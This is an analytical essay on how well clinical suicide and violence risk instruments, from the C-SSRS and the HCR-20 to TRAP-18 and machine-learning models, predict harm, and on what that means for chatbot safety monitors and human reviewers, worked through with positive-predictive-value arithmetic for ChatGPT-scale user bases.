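
Machine learning can use hundreds of facts from a medical record, while the older scales are short and crude, but a 2021 meta-analysis did not show that it predicts suicide better than clinicians' judgement. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* (Corke, Mullin and colleagues) compared 102 prediction models, ranging from clinicians' judgement to machine learning. The odds of suicide in the high-risk group were 11.6 times those of other patients for machine learning and 4.7 times for clinical judgement, but the estimates were too uncertain to show a real difference. Across all the models, sensitivity was 44%, and PPV was 2.8% in the studies that followed whole groups of patients. These figures probably overstate how well the models work, because the meta-analysis left out results from validation studies, which test a model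 on new people.

Spittal and colleagues reviewed 53 machine-learning studies covering 35 million records and about 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. Pooled sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82% and specificity from 91% to 95%, depending on the outcome and study design. PPV was between 6% and 17% at the base rates in the studies, and it would fall much further in a population where suicide is rarer. When a study reported several results, the reviewers generally used the more favourable one, such as the result from the best-fitting model or the longest follow-up. They concluded that the algorithms were too inaccurate to screen for people at risk or to decide who should get treatment.

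Spittal and colleagues also say that the algorithms are no better than the traditional scales, but this claim fits their numbers less well. They report positive likelihood ratios of 6.5 to 9.9 for the algorithms, while the pooled figures from Large and colleagues give about 2.7. Some of this gap comes from the choice of cut-off, because many machine-learning studies flag only the top 5% of patients, and a stricter cut-off tends to raise any instrument's likelihood ratio. The algorithms may still be somewhat better.

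One model in the review used a strict cut-off on data from 82,500 American veterans of the Gulf War. Sixty percent of the veterans it flagged went on to harm themselves, which is an unusually high PPV, but it missed nearly three-quarters of the veterans who harmed themselves.

### One week after a C-SSRS screening

Large and colleagues found no study that measured suicides over less than a month, while a monitor has to deal with the next few hours or days. The Stockholm study by Bjureberg and colleagues comes closest to that situation, since it counted deaths within a week of a C-SSRS screening. Its figures for a score of 3 or more (13 suicides among 18,684 patients, with a sensitivity of 56.5% and a specificity of 75.6%) are enough to work out the PPV:

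suicides flagged = 56.5% × 13 ≈ 7.3

other patients flagged = 24.4% × 18,671 ≈ 4,556

PPV = 7.3 ÷ (7.3 + 4,556) ≈ 0.16%

About one flagged patient in 620 died by suicide within the week. The raw rate is slightly higher, at seven deaths among 3,776 patients, or about one in 540. The two figures differ because nearly a fifth of patients had no rating for suicidal thoughts, and the researchers estimated the missing scores.

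Patients with higher scores were still more likely to die by suicide. The risk was about one in 1,400 for all the patients, one in 620 for those who scored 3 or more and one in 2,500 for those who scored lower. That is a fourfold difference, and Large and colleagues describe an odds ratio not much higher than four as a strong effect. A score can therefore be strongly associated with suicide and still be nearly useless for predicting which patients will die. A hospital can use it to identify the group that will have more deaths, but almost everyone in both groups survives the week.

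Thirteen deaths are also too few to estimate sensitivity precisely. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 53.7% to 59.2%, which is far too narrow. A standard calculation for seven deaths flagged out of 13 gives roughly 25% to 81%. This uncertainty has much less effect on the PPV, because almost all positive results were false alarms. If the screener had flagged all 13 people who died, with the same specificity, the PPV would still have been below 0.3%. Bjureberg and colleagues calculate that even a hypothetical test with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity would have had a PPV of only 1.3%.

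The rarity of suicide doesn't fully explain why prediction fails. *Short term risk of non-fatal and fatal suicidal behaviours* (Lindh, Waern and colleagues, 2018) tested a fuller version of the C-SSRS, administered by specially trained staff, on 804 adults who had recently harmed themselves. Within six months 165 of them, about one in five, had attempted suicide or died by it, so the outcome was common. Yet the total score had an AUC of only 0.65. At one cut-off, with a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 54%, about 28% of flagged patients had the outcome, compared with 21% of all patients.

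These patients were hard to tell apart because 86% of them had reported one of the two most severe levels of suicidal thinking. The scale might separate a more mixed population better. Twelve of the 29 patients who denied having any suicidal thoughts in the past month had just attempted suicide, which is more worrying for anyone building a monitor.

### Whether treatment hides the scales' accuracy

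Defenders of prediction reasonably object that effective care would make an accurate scale look inaccurate in all these figures. If a scale flags a patient and the hospital then saves that patient's life, the study counts the flag as a false alarm. Large and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own analysis, because none of the studies they pooled could separate the patients' risk from the effect of their treatment.

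The Stockholm data allow a rough check. Staff admitted 1,928 of the 3,776 patients who scored 3 or more, and the paper reports how many of the admitted patients and how many of the others later died by suicide.

| Time since screening | Deaths among 1,928 admitted | Deaths among 1,848 not admitted |
|---|---:|---:|
| One week | 3 | 4 |
| One month | 9 | 6 |
| One year | 24 | 13 |

In the first week, 0.16% of admitted patients died, compared with 0.22% of the others. Hospital care may have protected people, but with only seven deaths the difference could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval is consistent with admission preventing most deaths or tripling them. By the end of the year, more of the admitted patients had died, perhaps because staff had admitted the most ill patients. The comparison also doesn't show what happens without treatment, because many flagged patients went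 to an outpatient clinic within days.

Treatment can't plausibly explain why the PPV is so low. Even if admission prevented nine out of every ten suicides in the first week, 30 of the admitted patients would have died without it, instead of three. That would make 34 deaths among the 3,776 flagged patients and raise the PPV to only 0.9%.

The objection is stronger against the claim about missed cases. Suppose treatment had prevented half of the suicides in the high-risk groups that Large and colleagues studied. Even without treatment, only about 11% of high-risk patients would have died by suicide, but the high-risk groups would have accounted for 72% of all suicides instead of 56%. The finding that about half of suicides come from lower-risk patients may therefore understate how well the scales sorted people.

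An effect that large would be surprising. Lundahl (2025), in *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals*, reviews evidence that hospital admission has not been shown to reduce suicide and may increase it for some patients. Trials that randomly assign clinics to use a prediction model or carry on as usual would give a better answer. Seyedsalehi and Fazel describe one under way in American mental health clinics, with suicide attempts as the outcome.

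### Whether a severity scale has to predict anything

Supporters of using clinical scales in monitors can accept all of this, since they claim to measure only what a person says now. Bjureberg and colleagues take a similar position. They think the screener can help staff start a structured conversation about suicide, and that its score can guide decisions for which false alarms are acceptable, such as whether to assess a patient more fully, make a safety plan or follow up by phone. In their view, the risk among high scorers was too low to justify admitting all of them to hospital. They also warn clinicians not to use a low score as a reason to dismiss a patient who voices suicidal concerns.

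The English committee was stricter. It considered using scales as an aid to clinical assessment, with no prediction involved, and decided that the harms outweighed the benefits. Yet NG225 itself prioritises some people by severity. Family doctors should prioritise referral when a patient's distress is high or rising or when suicidal intent is increasing. Emergency staff have to quickly check whether there is immediate concern for the person's safety, and people should get follow-up within 48 hours if concerns about their safety continue. NICE seems to accept that severity can bring help forward, but it objects to using a score to decide that someone should get no help.

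A monitor could follow the same rule. A high grade could prompt the chatbot to ask a direct question, show a help line or bring in a reviewer, but a low grade would never take away help the user would otherwise get. Many of these responses would go to people who were never going to attempt suicide, and most of those people would lose little.

The rule does not support calling the police or a relative based on a grade. Lundahl similarly accepts that a low PPV could be tolerable if a flag led only to useful, harmless help. She doubts that real-time monitoring will raise the PPV much, because few suicides happen within any short period and changing circumstances often trigger them.

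### Care that follows need

Under NG225, everyone who has self-harmed should have a psychosocial assessment, which is a private conversation with a mental health professional. The two discuss why the person self-harmed, what matters to them, what has happened in the past, what is coming up, what protects them and what would help, then write a care plan together. *New guidance for self-harm*, an editorial on the guideline, suggests that how the assessment is done may matter even more than what it covers, and recommends a compassionate and collaborative approach.

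Spittal and colleagues recommend that hospitals do three things for every patient they treat for self-harm: assess and respond to the person's needs, treat the risk factors that can be changed, and offer aftercare that has been shown to work. None of this requires a prediction. Cognitive behavioural therapy, for instance, can help people who have self-harmed without staff first identifying those at high risk.

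The evidence for this approach is encouraging but not especially strong. *Global prevalence of psychosocial assessment following hospital-treated self-harm* reports that assessment is associated with a lower risk of repeat self-harm, mainly among people new to psychiatric services. This could partly reflect differences between patients who are assessed and those who aren't. The guideline committee found that, in adults, therapies based on cognitive behavioural therapy reduced repeat self-harm at long-term follow-up but not at other times. Its review found no study comparing care with and without risk assessment, so nobody yet knows how many suicides or injuries the change would prevent.

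Hospitals also often fail to provide the assessments. In the English hospitals that Steeg and colleagues studied, only 55% of visits included one.

A chat service also has to find the people who need help among all its users, whereas hospital staff know whom to assess because the patient has arrived after harming themselves. The service would still need a monitor, but the monitor's job would be easier than deciding whether a message was level 2 or level 3. It would only have to detect that a user might be in distress, which software does fairly well, and the chatbot could then ask what had happened and what would help.

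NG225's advice for teachers, prison staff and others outside health care may be a better model for a chatbot, which is not a mental health professional. Under the guideline, those staff should treat the person with respect, get help for any urgent injury, seek advice from a professional and make sure the person knows where to find support. They aren't expected to estimate the chance of suicide.

This works well when software can give the help to everybody, but less well when the help takes a person's time. OpenAI estimates that more than a million users a week have conversations that point towards suicide, and no company could give each of them an hour with a clinician, so somebody has to decide whom the reviewers see first. Seyedsalehi and Fazel make a similar argument for hospitals, where they think good prediction tools could help direct scarce resources. Users could also be ranked by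 how urgently they need help, but that ranking will look a lot like a ranking of risk.

### Why the assessments persist

Clinicians still use risk scales despite decades of disappointing results. Steeg and colleagues cite a survey of 32 English hospitals that together used more than 20 different scales for patients who had self-harmed, with little agreement on which to choose. According to Lundahl, risk assessments remain common in Britain even after the change in guidance and are mandatory in many other countries.

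Lundahl argues that the assessments persist because they have become a ritual, a fixed routine that serves social purposes even when it has little medical value. Completing an assessment makes staff feel in control and shows the public that the service is doing something. After a suicide, regulators check whether staff completed the required forms, and in countries such as the United States a missing assessment can lead to a lawsuit. Clinicians who fear blame may then practise defensive medicine, admitting a patient or writing longer notes mainly to protect themselves. The comparison with ritual is an interpretation that Lundahl doesn't test, but the legal and regulatory pressure would be enough to keep many of the forms in use.

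Under NG225, mental health professionals should write a narrative "risk formulation" for each patient, with no score, that sets concerns about safety alongside the person's strengths and difficulties. Lundahl argues that the formulation draws on much the same factors as the scales, so a clinician can follow the new guideline while doing roughly what they did before.

Official bodies also disagree. In a 2024 guideline, the US Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense treat screening with validated tools as an important part of routine care, but say that the effect of prediction models on suicide rates is still unknown. Spittal and colleagues note that the US Joint Commission recommends asking everyone over 12 in behavioural health services about suicidal thoughts. The US Preventive Services Task Force does not advise primary care doctors to screen for suicide risk.

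Another, more sympathetic explanation is that a doctor in an emergency department has to decide that night who can go home, with or without a scale. Without one, the doctor has to rely on their own judgement, which had the lowest odds ratio of any method in the comparison by Corke and colleagues, although the difference was not statistically significant.

Chatbot companies face similar pressure because California's law lets injured users sue them. Some may adopt a clinical scale for legal protection, whether or not it helps their users.

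## The case for giving the instruments to human reviewers

In the third view, software flags conversations that may be serious, and trained reviewers read them and apply a structured method before anyone decides what to do. Supporters can accept most of the criticism of the other two views. Software detects possible danger fairly well but rates its severity poorly, so they would use it only for detection. Scores are also a poor guide to who will die, so they would not send police to someone's home because of a score.

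Advocates of giving reviewers these instruments still have to explain why a reviewer needs one when an experienced person could read the chat and judge the risk unaided. Their best evidence comes from research on violence. *The empirical evidence base for the use of the HCR-20* (Challinor, Ogundalu and colleagues, 2021) points out that researchers have known for more than half a century that statistical rules predict better than clinicians working without any structure. But actuarial instruments rely mostly on fixed facts, so they identify little that a clinician could help change. Structured professional judgement avoids that problem and still requires the assessor to consider every item, which makes it harder to fixate on one alarming remark.

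### The seven steps of the HCR-20

The current HCR-20 is version 3, from 2013. Its developers' one-page *Rating Sheet for Version 3 of the HCR-20* (Douglas, Hart and colleagues, 2013) lists all twenty items. An assessor works through seven steps.

1. Gather information. The assessor reads the person's records and talks to them. An American government resource, Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse's *Risk Assessment Tool Profile*, lists an interview as required.

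2. Rate whether each item is present, partly or possibly present, or absent. Ten historical items cover the person's past, including earlier violence, employment, substance use and mental disorder. Five clinical items cover recent problems, such as violent thoughts and instability, and five risk-management items cover problems to come, such as poor support or stress. *Predicting violence in female forensic inpatients with substance use disorders* gives the usual periods as the last six months and the next six. An assessor with no reliable information on an item leaves it out.

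3. Judge how relevant each item is to this person's risk. Someone may drink heavily and never have been violent when drunk.

4. Form an explanation of why this person might become violent, which clinicians call a formulation. Palo Alto University's *Do Risk Formulations Differ Depending on which Version of the HCR-20* mentions one common scheme, which sorts the factors into those that made the person vulnerable, those that set the problem off, those that keep it going and those that protect against it.

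5. Imagine scenarios: what the person might do, to whom, how soon and how badly.

6. Plan how to manage the risk, through treatment, supervision, monitoring and steps to keep a possible victim safe.

7. Give three summary ratings of low, moderate or high. One covers future violence and how much priority the case deserves, one covers serious physical harm, and one covers imminent violence. The form also has a space for the date of the next assessment.

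The developers tell users not to add up the item ratings, so two people with the same items present can receive different summary ratings. The method is designed to allow this, which also makes it hard to test.

### What a reviewer could rate from a chat

Suppose a man writes to a chatbot on three evenings in one week. A month ago, his supervisor fired him from his third job in two years. He is running out of money, drinking every night and barely sleeping. His brother has stopped answering his calls. He mentions that he got into fights when he was younger. On the third evening, he writes that he keeps picturing himself hurting the supervisor, that the supervisor deserves it, and that these thoughts frighten him. The software flags the last message, and a reviewer opens the conversation.

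| Part of the HCR-20 | Items the reviewer could rate | Items left blank |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | Employment (present); violence, substance use, violent attitudes (partly or possibly present) | Other antisocial behaviour, relationships, major mental disorder, personality disorder, traumatic experiences, response to treatment or supervision |
| Clinical | Violent ideation or intent (present); instability (partly present); poor insight (apparently absent) | Symptoms of major mental disorder, response to treatment or supervision |
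| Risk management | Stress or coping (present); personal support (partly present) | Professional services and plans, living situation, response to treatment or supervision |

The reviewer can rate nine of the twenty items, only three of them as definitely present, and all nine ratings depend on the man's own account. The reviewer doesn't know important facts, including whether the man has a conviction for assault, whether a doctor is already treating him, and whether the dismissal happened as he describes it or is part of a delusion. A hospital psychologist could answer most of these questions with a set of records and an hour's conversation.

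Some services would stop the assessment at this point. In the Australian state of Victoria, prison staff first rate the historical items from a woman's file and go on to the full HCR-20 only if she scores at least 8 out of 20, according to *Discriminative and predictive validity of risk assessment measures for women incarcerated*. With six of his ten historical items blank, the invented man would score 5. He would miss the full assessment because his record was incomplete, even though he had described wanting to hurt a particular person that same evening.

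The later steps suit a chat reviewer better. The reviewer can write a provisional explanation that a man with some history of fighting has lost his job, that drink and lack of sleep are making things worse, and that his alarm at his own thoughts is a good sign. The scenarios might be that the anger fades, that he confronts the supervisor while drunk, or that he harms himself. Writing these down forces the reviewer to consider suicide in a case that the software flagged for violence. It also shows what to find out next, and the chatbot could ask him some of it, such as whether anyone is with him tonight.

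Reviewers have the least to offer in managing risk. A clinic can bring an appointment forward or change a prescription, whereas a chat company's options are to change what the chatbot does, show a help line, close the account or tell somebody.

### How well the instruments predict violence

A 2012 meta-analysis of risk instruments pooled 73 samples with nearly 25,000 people in 13 countries, of whom 24% offended over an average of about four years. When researchers used the instruments to predict violent offences, the median positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who went on to offend, was 41%. The median negative predictive value, the share of cleared people who did not offend, was 91%. A court or hospital would have to detain a median of two flagged people to prevent one violent offence. The analysts judged that the instruments should not be the sole basis for detaining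 or releasing anyone.

*Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) covers 50 studies of 36 instruments, with 10,460 people, all of them patients who had left secure psychiatric hospitals. Version 2 of the HCR-20, which ends in a professional's judgement, and the VRAG, which ends in a formula, ranked people equally well, each with a pooled AUC of 0.69 for violent reoffending. Only nine studies reported measures such as PPV, which ranged from 30% to 74%.

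The reviewers rated 49 of the 50 studies as having a high risk of bias, mainly because of weak statistical analysis, and only one study checked calibration. There were too few suitable studies of version 3 of the HCR-20 to pool. Ratings on version 3 and the older version correlate at between 0.69 and 0.90, according to *The Factor Structure and Validity of the Psychopathy Checklist‐Short Version*, so the older results probably apply in part to version 3.

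A PPV of 41% looks far better than the figures for suicide, which were often below 5%. Most of the difference comes from how common the outcome is. A base rate of 24% and a PPV of 41% imply a likelihood ratio of about 2.2:

odds before = 24 ÷ 76 ≈ 0.32

odds after = 41 ÷ 59 ≈ 0.69

likelihood ratio = 0.69 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 2.2

This figure is rough, since the 24% covers all kinds of offence and the 41% is a median for violent ones. Still, it is close to the 2.3 for the C-SSRS in the Stockholm emergency department. The violence instruments seem to separate higher-risk from lower-risk people about as well as the suicide scales do, but researchers tested them on people who had already been violent and followed those people for years.

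PPV depends on the length of follow-up as much as on the population. Discharged forensic patients commit new violent offences at a rate of about 4% a year, according to a meta-analysis that Ogonah and colleagues cite. That is about one patient in 1,300 in any given week, almost the same as the rate of suicide in the week after screening in Stockholm. If the likelihood ratio stayed at 2.2, the PPV for violence within a week would be about 0.17%, against 0.16% for the C-SSRS. The true figure would be higher, because official records miss much violence, but a PPV of 41% over four years is still little help to a reviewer who needs to judge the risk over the next few days.

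The probability of violence associated with a rating of "high" also varies from place to place. An analysis of 57 samples found that the share of high-risk people who were violent had a median of 13% a year, but in half of the samples it was below 6.5% or above 19%. For the HCR-20 alone, it ranged from 5% to 100%. Rates were higher in samples where violence was more common among the other people.

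In the Ogonah review, the ten historical items on their own had a pooled AUC of 0.72, at least as good as the full twenty. A chat company's reviewer with only a transcript is least able to rate those ten items.

### Whether the professional judgement has been tested

Supporters of the middle view want the whole procedure, including the explanation, scenarios and plan, but much less research supports this. Challinor and colleagues examined 206 studies that used the HCR-20. Of the 191 that used version 2, 92% relied on summed item scores, which the developers tell clinicians not to use. Of the 21 that used version 3, one examined the quality of the explanations and none examined the scenarios or management plans. Most of the evidence for the HCR-20, the best-known judgement-based instrument, therefore supports using it as an actuarial one.

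Prediction may also be the wrong test, since the HCR-20 is supposed to help staff prevent violence. Challinor and colleagues found one study that tested whether it does. On a prison wing with 47 residents, the average number of violent incidents fell from 14 a year to 5 after staff learned the method and used it to plan how to manage each man. But the researchers compared the wing only with its own past, so a new manager or the departure of two or three difficult residents could have produced some of the drop. Coid, Kallis and colleagues knew of only one randomised trial of a structured judgement instrument when they wrote *Identifying Causal Risk Factors for Violence among Discharged Patients* (2015), and it had found no reduction in violence.

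Coid and colleagues' study is the most useful one here for thinking about monitors. They followed 409 patients discharged from secure units in England and Wales into the community. Researchers rated the patients on the HCR-20 at discharge and again after six and twelve months, using records and interviews with staff who knew them. About 14% were violent in the first six months and 12.5% in the second.

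Version 3 did poorly when ratings from one six-month period were used to predict violence in the next. Six of the ten historical items did no better than chance, and violent thoughts or intent had an AUC of 0.64. When the ratings were compared with violence in the same six months, the AUCs for violent thoughts and instability both rose from 0.64 to 0.79, and the AUC for stress rose from 0.60 to 0.75. These three items also accounted statistically for the effects of the other changeable ones, such as poor insight or a bad living situation.

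Coid and colleagues concluded that researchers should give up on prediction and look for causes that staff can treat. The result is partly encouraging for chat reviewers, because violent thoughts, instability and stress are among the few items that a conversation can reveal, and the invented man showed all three. But nobody knows whether these signs came before the violence or after it. A patient who attacked someone in March will probably look unstable and violent to whoever rates the whole period in June. The researchers think it more plausible that the thoughts led to the violence, and they may be right, but an association within the same six months doesn't establish that a reviewer could use the thoughts as a warning.

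### Tools for the next 24 hours

Psychiatric wards, like chat services, need to assess a person's risk today. Nurses on many wards use short checklists of what they have just seen. The six items on the Brøset Violence Checklist are confusion, irritability, boisterousness, verbal threats, physical threats and attacks on objects. According to *Effects of Implementing the Short-Term Assessment of Risk and Treatability*, a total score of 0 means low risk, 1 or 2 calls for preventive measures, and 3 or more calls for immediate preventive measures and a plan for handling an attack.

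The largest study of such a tool tested the Dynamic Appraisal of Situational Aggression (DASA), a seven-item checklist. Working independently of its developers, Moscovici, Farrokhi and colleagues analysed 88,124 daily scores from 3,819 patients in a Toronto hospital (*Violence risk prediction in mental health inpatient settings*, 2024). They counted only each patient's first incident, and included verbal and physical aggression towards people or property. An incident followed within 24 hours of 0.3% of scores of 0 or 1, 1.5% of scores of 2 or 3, and 3.6% of scores of 4 or more. The AUC was 0.73.

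These counts give a likelihood ratio of about 5 for a score of 4 or more, roughly twice the figure for the long-term instruments, although that cut-off identified only 39% of the incidents. Recent behaviour seems to help with short-term prediction. But more than 96% of high scores were not followed by an incident within the day, even on wards where almost half the patients were there involuntarily. Some of those scores may have been right, because 59% of patients with a high score received extra medication for agitation, which may have prevented incidents.

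Adding a person's impression to the checklist may improve it. In *Predicting inpatient violence using an extended version of the Brøset-Violence-Checklist* (Abderhalden, Needham and colleagues, 2006), nurses added their own rating of the danger to the six items. The combination had an AUC of 0.95 on the patients used to develop it and 0.89 on new patients. This is some of the better evidence for keeping a human in the process, though the nurses had spent hours in the same rooms as the patients.

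Unlike the HCR-20, ward tools also have evidence from randomised trials that using them reduces harm. *Alternatives to the Use of Mechanical Restraints in the Management of Agitation* reports a trial of the Brøset checklist in which violent events fell by 41% and coercive measures by 27%. *Validation of a violence risk screening for youth in psychiatric inpatient care* lists three such trials, in Switzerland, the Netherlands and Denmark, with reductions of 30% to 70%.

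The results are not all good. *Monitoring risk assessment on an acute psychiatric ward* (Florisse and Delespaul, 2020) compared the 26 weeks before a Dutch ward introduced risk monitoring with the 26 weeks after. Aggression did not fall, patients spent over ten hours longer in seclusion on average, and nurses felt more stressed. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but it is a reason to worry that staff may respond to a high score with seclusion when that is the easiest option.

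The trials probably worked because a nurse who sees a high score can go and talk to the patient, and a 4% chance of an incident is enough to justify a conversation. A chat reviewer can't go to the user in person, and most of the Brøset items have no equivalent in text. A transcript may contain a verbal threat and perhaps confusion or irritability, but a reviewer can't see physical behavior such as throwing a chair. The design of the ward tools does transfer: staff rate a few observable signs, repeat the ratings every day, and have a mild response ready for a high score.

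The instruments also leave a gap for teenagers. The HCR-20 is for adults. *Instruments for Short‐Term (24 h) Violence Risk Assessment*, a review of 24-hour tools used with adolescents, includes nine studies of these tools, which reported AUCs from 0.50 to 0.95.

### Threat assessment for planned attacks

Most violence is impulsive, but the attacks that chat companies worry about most are planned. Police and security services use threat assessment for these, following a person of concern in real time and paying close attention to the possible target. *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* (Guldimann and Meloy, 2020) contrasts this with ordinary violence risk assessment, which places a person, at one point in time, in a group with a known rate of violence.

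Meloy developed the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, or TRAP-18. Ten of its items are long-standing characteristics, such as a personal grievance or a failed career. The other eight are warning behaviours, which tend to appear closer to an attack.

| Warning behaviour | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pathway | Researching, planning, preparing or carrying out an attack |
| Fixation | A growing preoccupation with a person or cause, while work and social life deteriorate |
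| Identification | Seeing oneself as a warrior, or identifying with earlier attackers |
| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, unrelated to the target |
| Energy burst | A rise in activity connected with the target |
| Leakage | Telling a third party about an intention to attack |
| Last resort | A conviction that violence is necessary and that time is short |
| Directly communicated threat | Threatening the target or the police beforehand |

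This list fits a conversation much better than the HCR-20 does. People can express fixation, identification and last resort in words, and telling a chatbot about a planned attack would arguably count as leakage. Guldimann and Meloy suggest that a single warning behaviour justifies active management of the case, while the long-standing characteristics alone justify only watching it. The Swedish Defence Research Agency has already built some of the warning behaviours into a tool that looks for linguistic markers in what lone attackers write online.

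It is much less certain whether the behaviours distinguish attackers from other people. In a sample of 111 lone-actor terrorists, at least 77% had shown pathway, fixation, identification and leakage. That figure is a kind of sensitivity, and it doesn't measure how many harmless people show the same behaviours. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, a case study co-written by Meloy, lists pathway, identification, energy burst and last resort as the four behaviours that have separated attackers from non-attackers in several studies. The list omits fixation and leakage, which are probably the two a chat reviewer would see most often.

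*Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 studies of six such tools. TRAP-18 ratings had a strong correlation, 0.62, with having carried out an attack. But the results varied a great deal between studies, and the researchers in every study already knew the outcome when they rated people. Nearly all the samples also came from public sources such as news reports. Journalists look much more closely into the lives of people who have killed than of people who haven't, so warning signs are bound to turn up more often for attackers.

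The review also found that two raters usually agreed well in research settings, with kappa values (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.76 to 0.93. In one of the two studies set in real workplaces, kappa was between 0.47 and 0.80. Content moderators working through a queue would be closer to the workplace setting.

Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues still consider the tools useful as checklists, as long as nobody bases a security decision on them alone. Allely and Wicks make a similar argument in *The feasibility and utility of the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18)*. They think attacks are so rare that predicting who will commit one is probably impossible, but that people can prevent them by responding to specific behaviour. A threat to a named person calls for some response, regardless of how likely the writer is to act on it.

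### The criteria OpenAI's reviewers use

OpenAI's process for handling violence risk, which it described in April 2026, already matches the middle view. Automated systems raise flags, human reviewers assess them, and a limited number of cases are investigated further. OpenAI acknowledges that the software may detect a signal but miss what the user meant, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult cases.

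The first reviewers to see a case decide both whether the user has broken OpenAI's rules and whether the user may commit violence. The two questions can have different answers. Someone who spends an evening trying to get forbidden information out of a chatbot may be a bored teenager, while the invented man with the supervisor may have broken no rule. OpenAI trains the reviewers on its own policies and protocols, and its post mentions no clinical or threat assessment instrument.

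OpenAI also hasn't published the "structured criteria" that staff use in the deeper investigation. They could be the TRAP-18, a list the company wrote itself, or a scoring formula. Outsiders don't know how many items there are, whether reviewers can mark one as unknown, or how the items lead to a decision. The company describes its criteria for police referrals as flexible, which could describe good structured judgement or no structure at all. Without the criteria, nobody outside the company can check whether two reviewers would agree on a case or whether their ratings are related to later violence. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* also criticised the post for leaving out the attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, although OpenAI's chief executive had just apologised for not alerting the police to an account connected with it.

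Rijo (2026) noted in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI gave no baseline for its count of police referrals. Readers therefore can't tell how many cases the reviewers considered or how many referrals turned out to be justified. Constantin reported that the company plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027.

Police and hospitals still use the HCR-20 and the TRAP-18 even though the items in both are public. A company might reasonably worry that publishing its criteria would teach dangerous users what to avoid saying. OpenAI could keep the criteria private and still publish how often two reviewers agreed when they separately rated the same few hundred cases.

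## How many alarms would be false when the outcome is rare

If the outcome is rare enough, nearly everything the software flags for human reviewers will be a false alarm, however skilled the reviewers are. Critics of prediction point out that this already happens in hospitals, where a much larger share of people are in danger than on a chat service. The arithmetic supports them when the outcome is a death or an attack. A smaller share of alarms would be false if the monitor only had to find people who are expressing suicidal intent, because that is more common.

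### From odds to PPV

A base rate of p is the same as odds of p to 1 − p. A flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, L, and turning the result back into a probability gives the PPV:

PPV = pL ÷ (pL + 1 − p)

When the outcome is rare, this is close to p × L. A likelihood ratio of 10 raises a risk of one in 10,000 to about one in 1,000.

Spittal and colleagues used this rule to estimate how a hypothetical algorithm would perform in populations with different yearly base rates. A ratio of 10 is a common minimum for a clinically useful test, and the algorithms in their review fell just short of it. At that ratio:

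- a base rate of 0.01% gives odds of 1 to 9,999 before the flag and 10 to 9,999 after it, a PPV of 0.1%
- a base rate of 2% gives odds of 2 to 98 before and 20 to 98 after, a PPV of 17%
- a base rate of 16% gives odds of 16 to 84 before and 160 to 84 after, a PPV of 66%

The table also includes a ratio of 2, which is roughly what the C-SSRS had in Stockholm, and a ratio of 50, which is far above the pooled results for machine learning.

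| Outcome within a year | Base rate | PPV at ratio 2 | PPV at ratio 10 | PPV at ratio 50 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Suicide after discharge from a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 20% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 3.9% | 17% | 51% |
| Self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 28% | 66% | 91% |

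Even the better figures are optimistic, because they cover a whole year while hospitals mostly need to know about the next few days or weeks. After discharge from a psychiatric hospital, 6.5% of patients harm themselves within a year but only 2.1% within four weeks. With a positive likelihood ratio of 20, the PPV is 58% over the year but 30% over the four weeks.

One model in the review had a ratio of about 850 for suicide within 90 days. This figure is probably a quirk of that study or of how the reviewers extracted its numbers, because two other models, tested on similar American patients over the same period, had ratios of 11 and 13. If the 850 were reliable, it would change the conclusion.

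### One week on ChatGPT

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2025* (2025). At a yearly suicide rate of 0.01%, about 80,000 people in a group that size would die by suicide in a year, or about 1,540 a week. This estimate uses only the group's size and the assumed rate, so it isn't evidence about whether the chatbot affects its users. An average user's weekly risk would be about one in 520,000.

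Suppose a monitor has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 10. The second column uses the 1.2 billion weekly users in OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

| In one week | 800 million users | 1.2 billion users |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expected suicides | 1,540 | 2,300 |
| People flagged | 40 million | 60 million |
| Suicides among people flagged | 770 | 1,150 |
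| PPV | 1 in 52,000 | 1 in 52,000 |

The PPV is about fifty times lower than the 0.1% in the earlier table because the window is a week instead of a year. A larger user base adds to the reviewers' work but leaves the PPV unchanged.

The yearly rate is a rough assumption, and people who use chatbots heavily may be at higher risk than the general population. But tripling the rate would raise the PPV to only one in 17,000. To reach a PPV of 1%, a monitor that flagged half the users who later died could flag only about one in 10,000 of the other users.

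A false-alarm rate of 5% is not a harsh assumption either. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 language models as judges of conversations with AI companions. Their false-alarm rates ranged from 3% to 90%, and only one model was below 5%. The test covered unsafe conversations in general, not only suicide, so a specialised classifier might do considerably better.

### Why clinic percentages do not transfer

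Users who tell a chatbot about a suicide plan are not average users, but applying the risk for clinic patients who say similar things to them produces an impossible number.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people. In Stockholm, seven of the 3,776 patients who scored 3 or more on the C-SSRS died by suicide within a week. Applying that rate to the ChatGPT users gives:

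1,200,000 × 7 ÷ 3,776 ≈ 2,200 deaths a week

But only about 1,540 suicides a week would be expected among all 800 million users, so the clinic rate is too high for this group even if every user who dies by suicide belongs to it. Because the rate is based on only seven deaths, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 900 to 4,600 deaths a week. The low end is possible, but only if 0.15% of users accounted for nearly 60% of all suicides among users.

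Most of the risk in the clinic figure reflects being a clinic patient rather than having a high score. As a group, the patients Bjureberg and colleagues studied had about 360 times the weekly risk of suicide assumed here for ChatGPT users. Those who scored 3 or more had a little over twice the group's risk.

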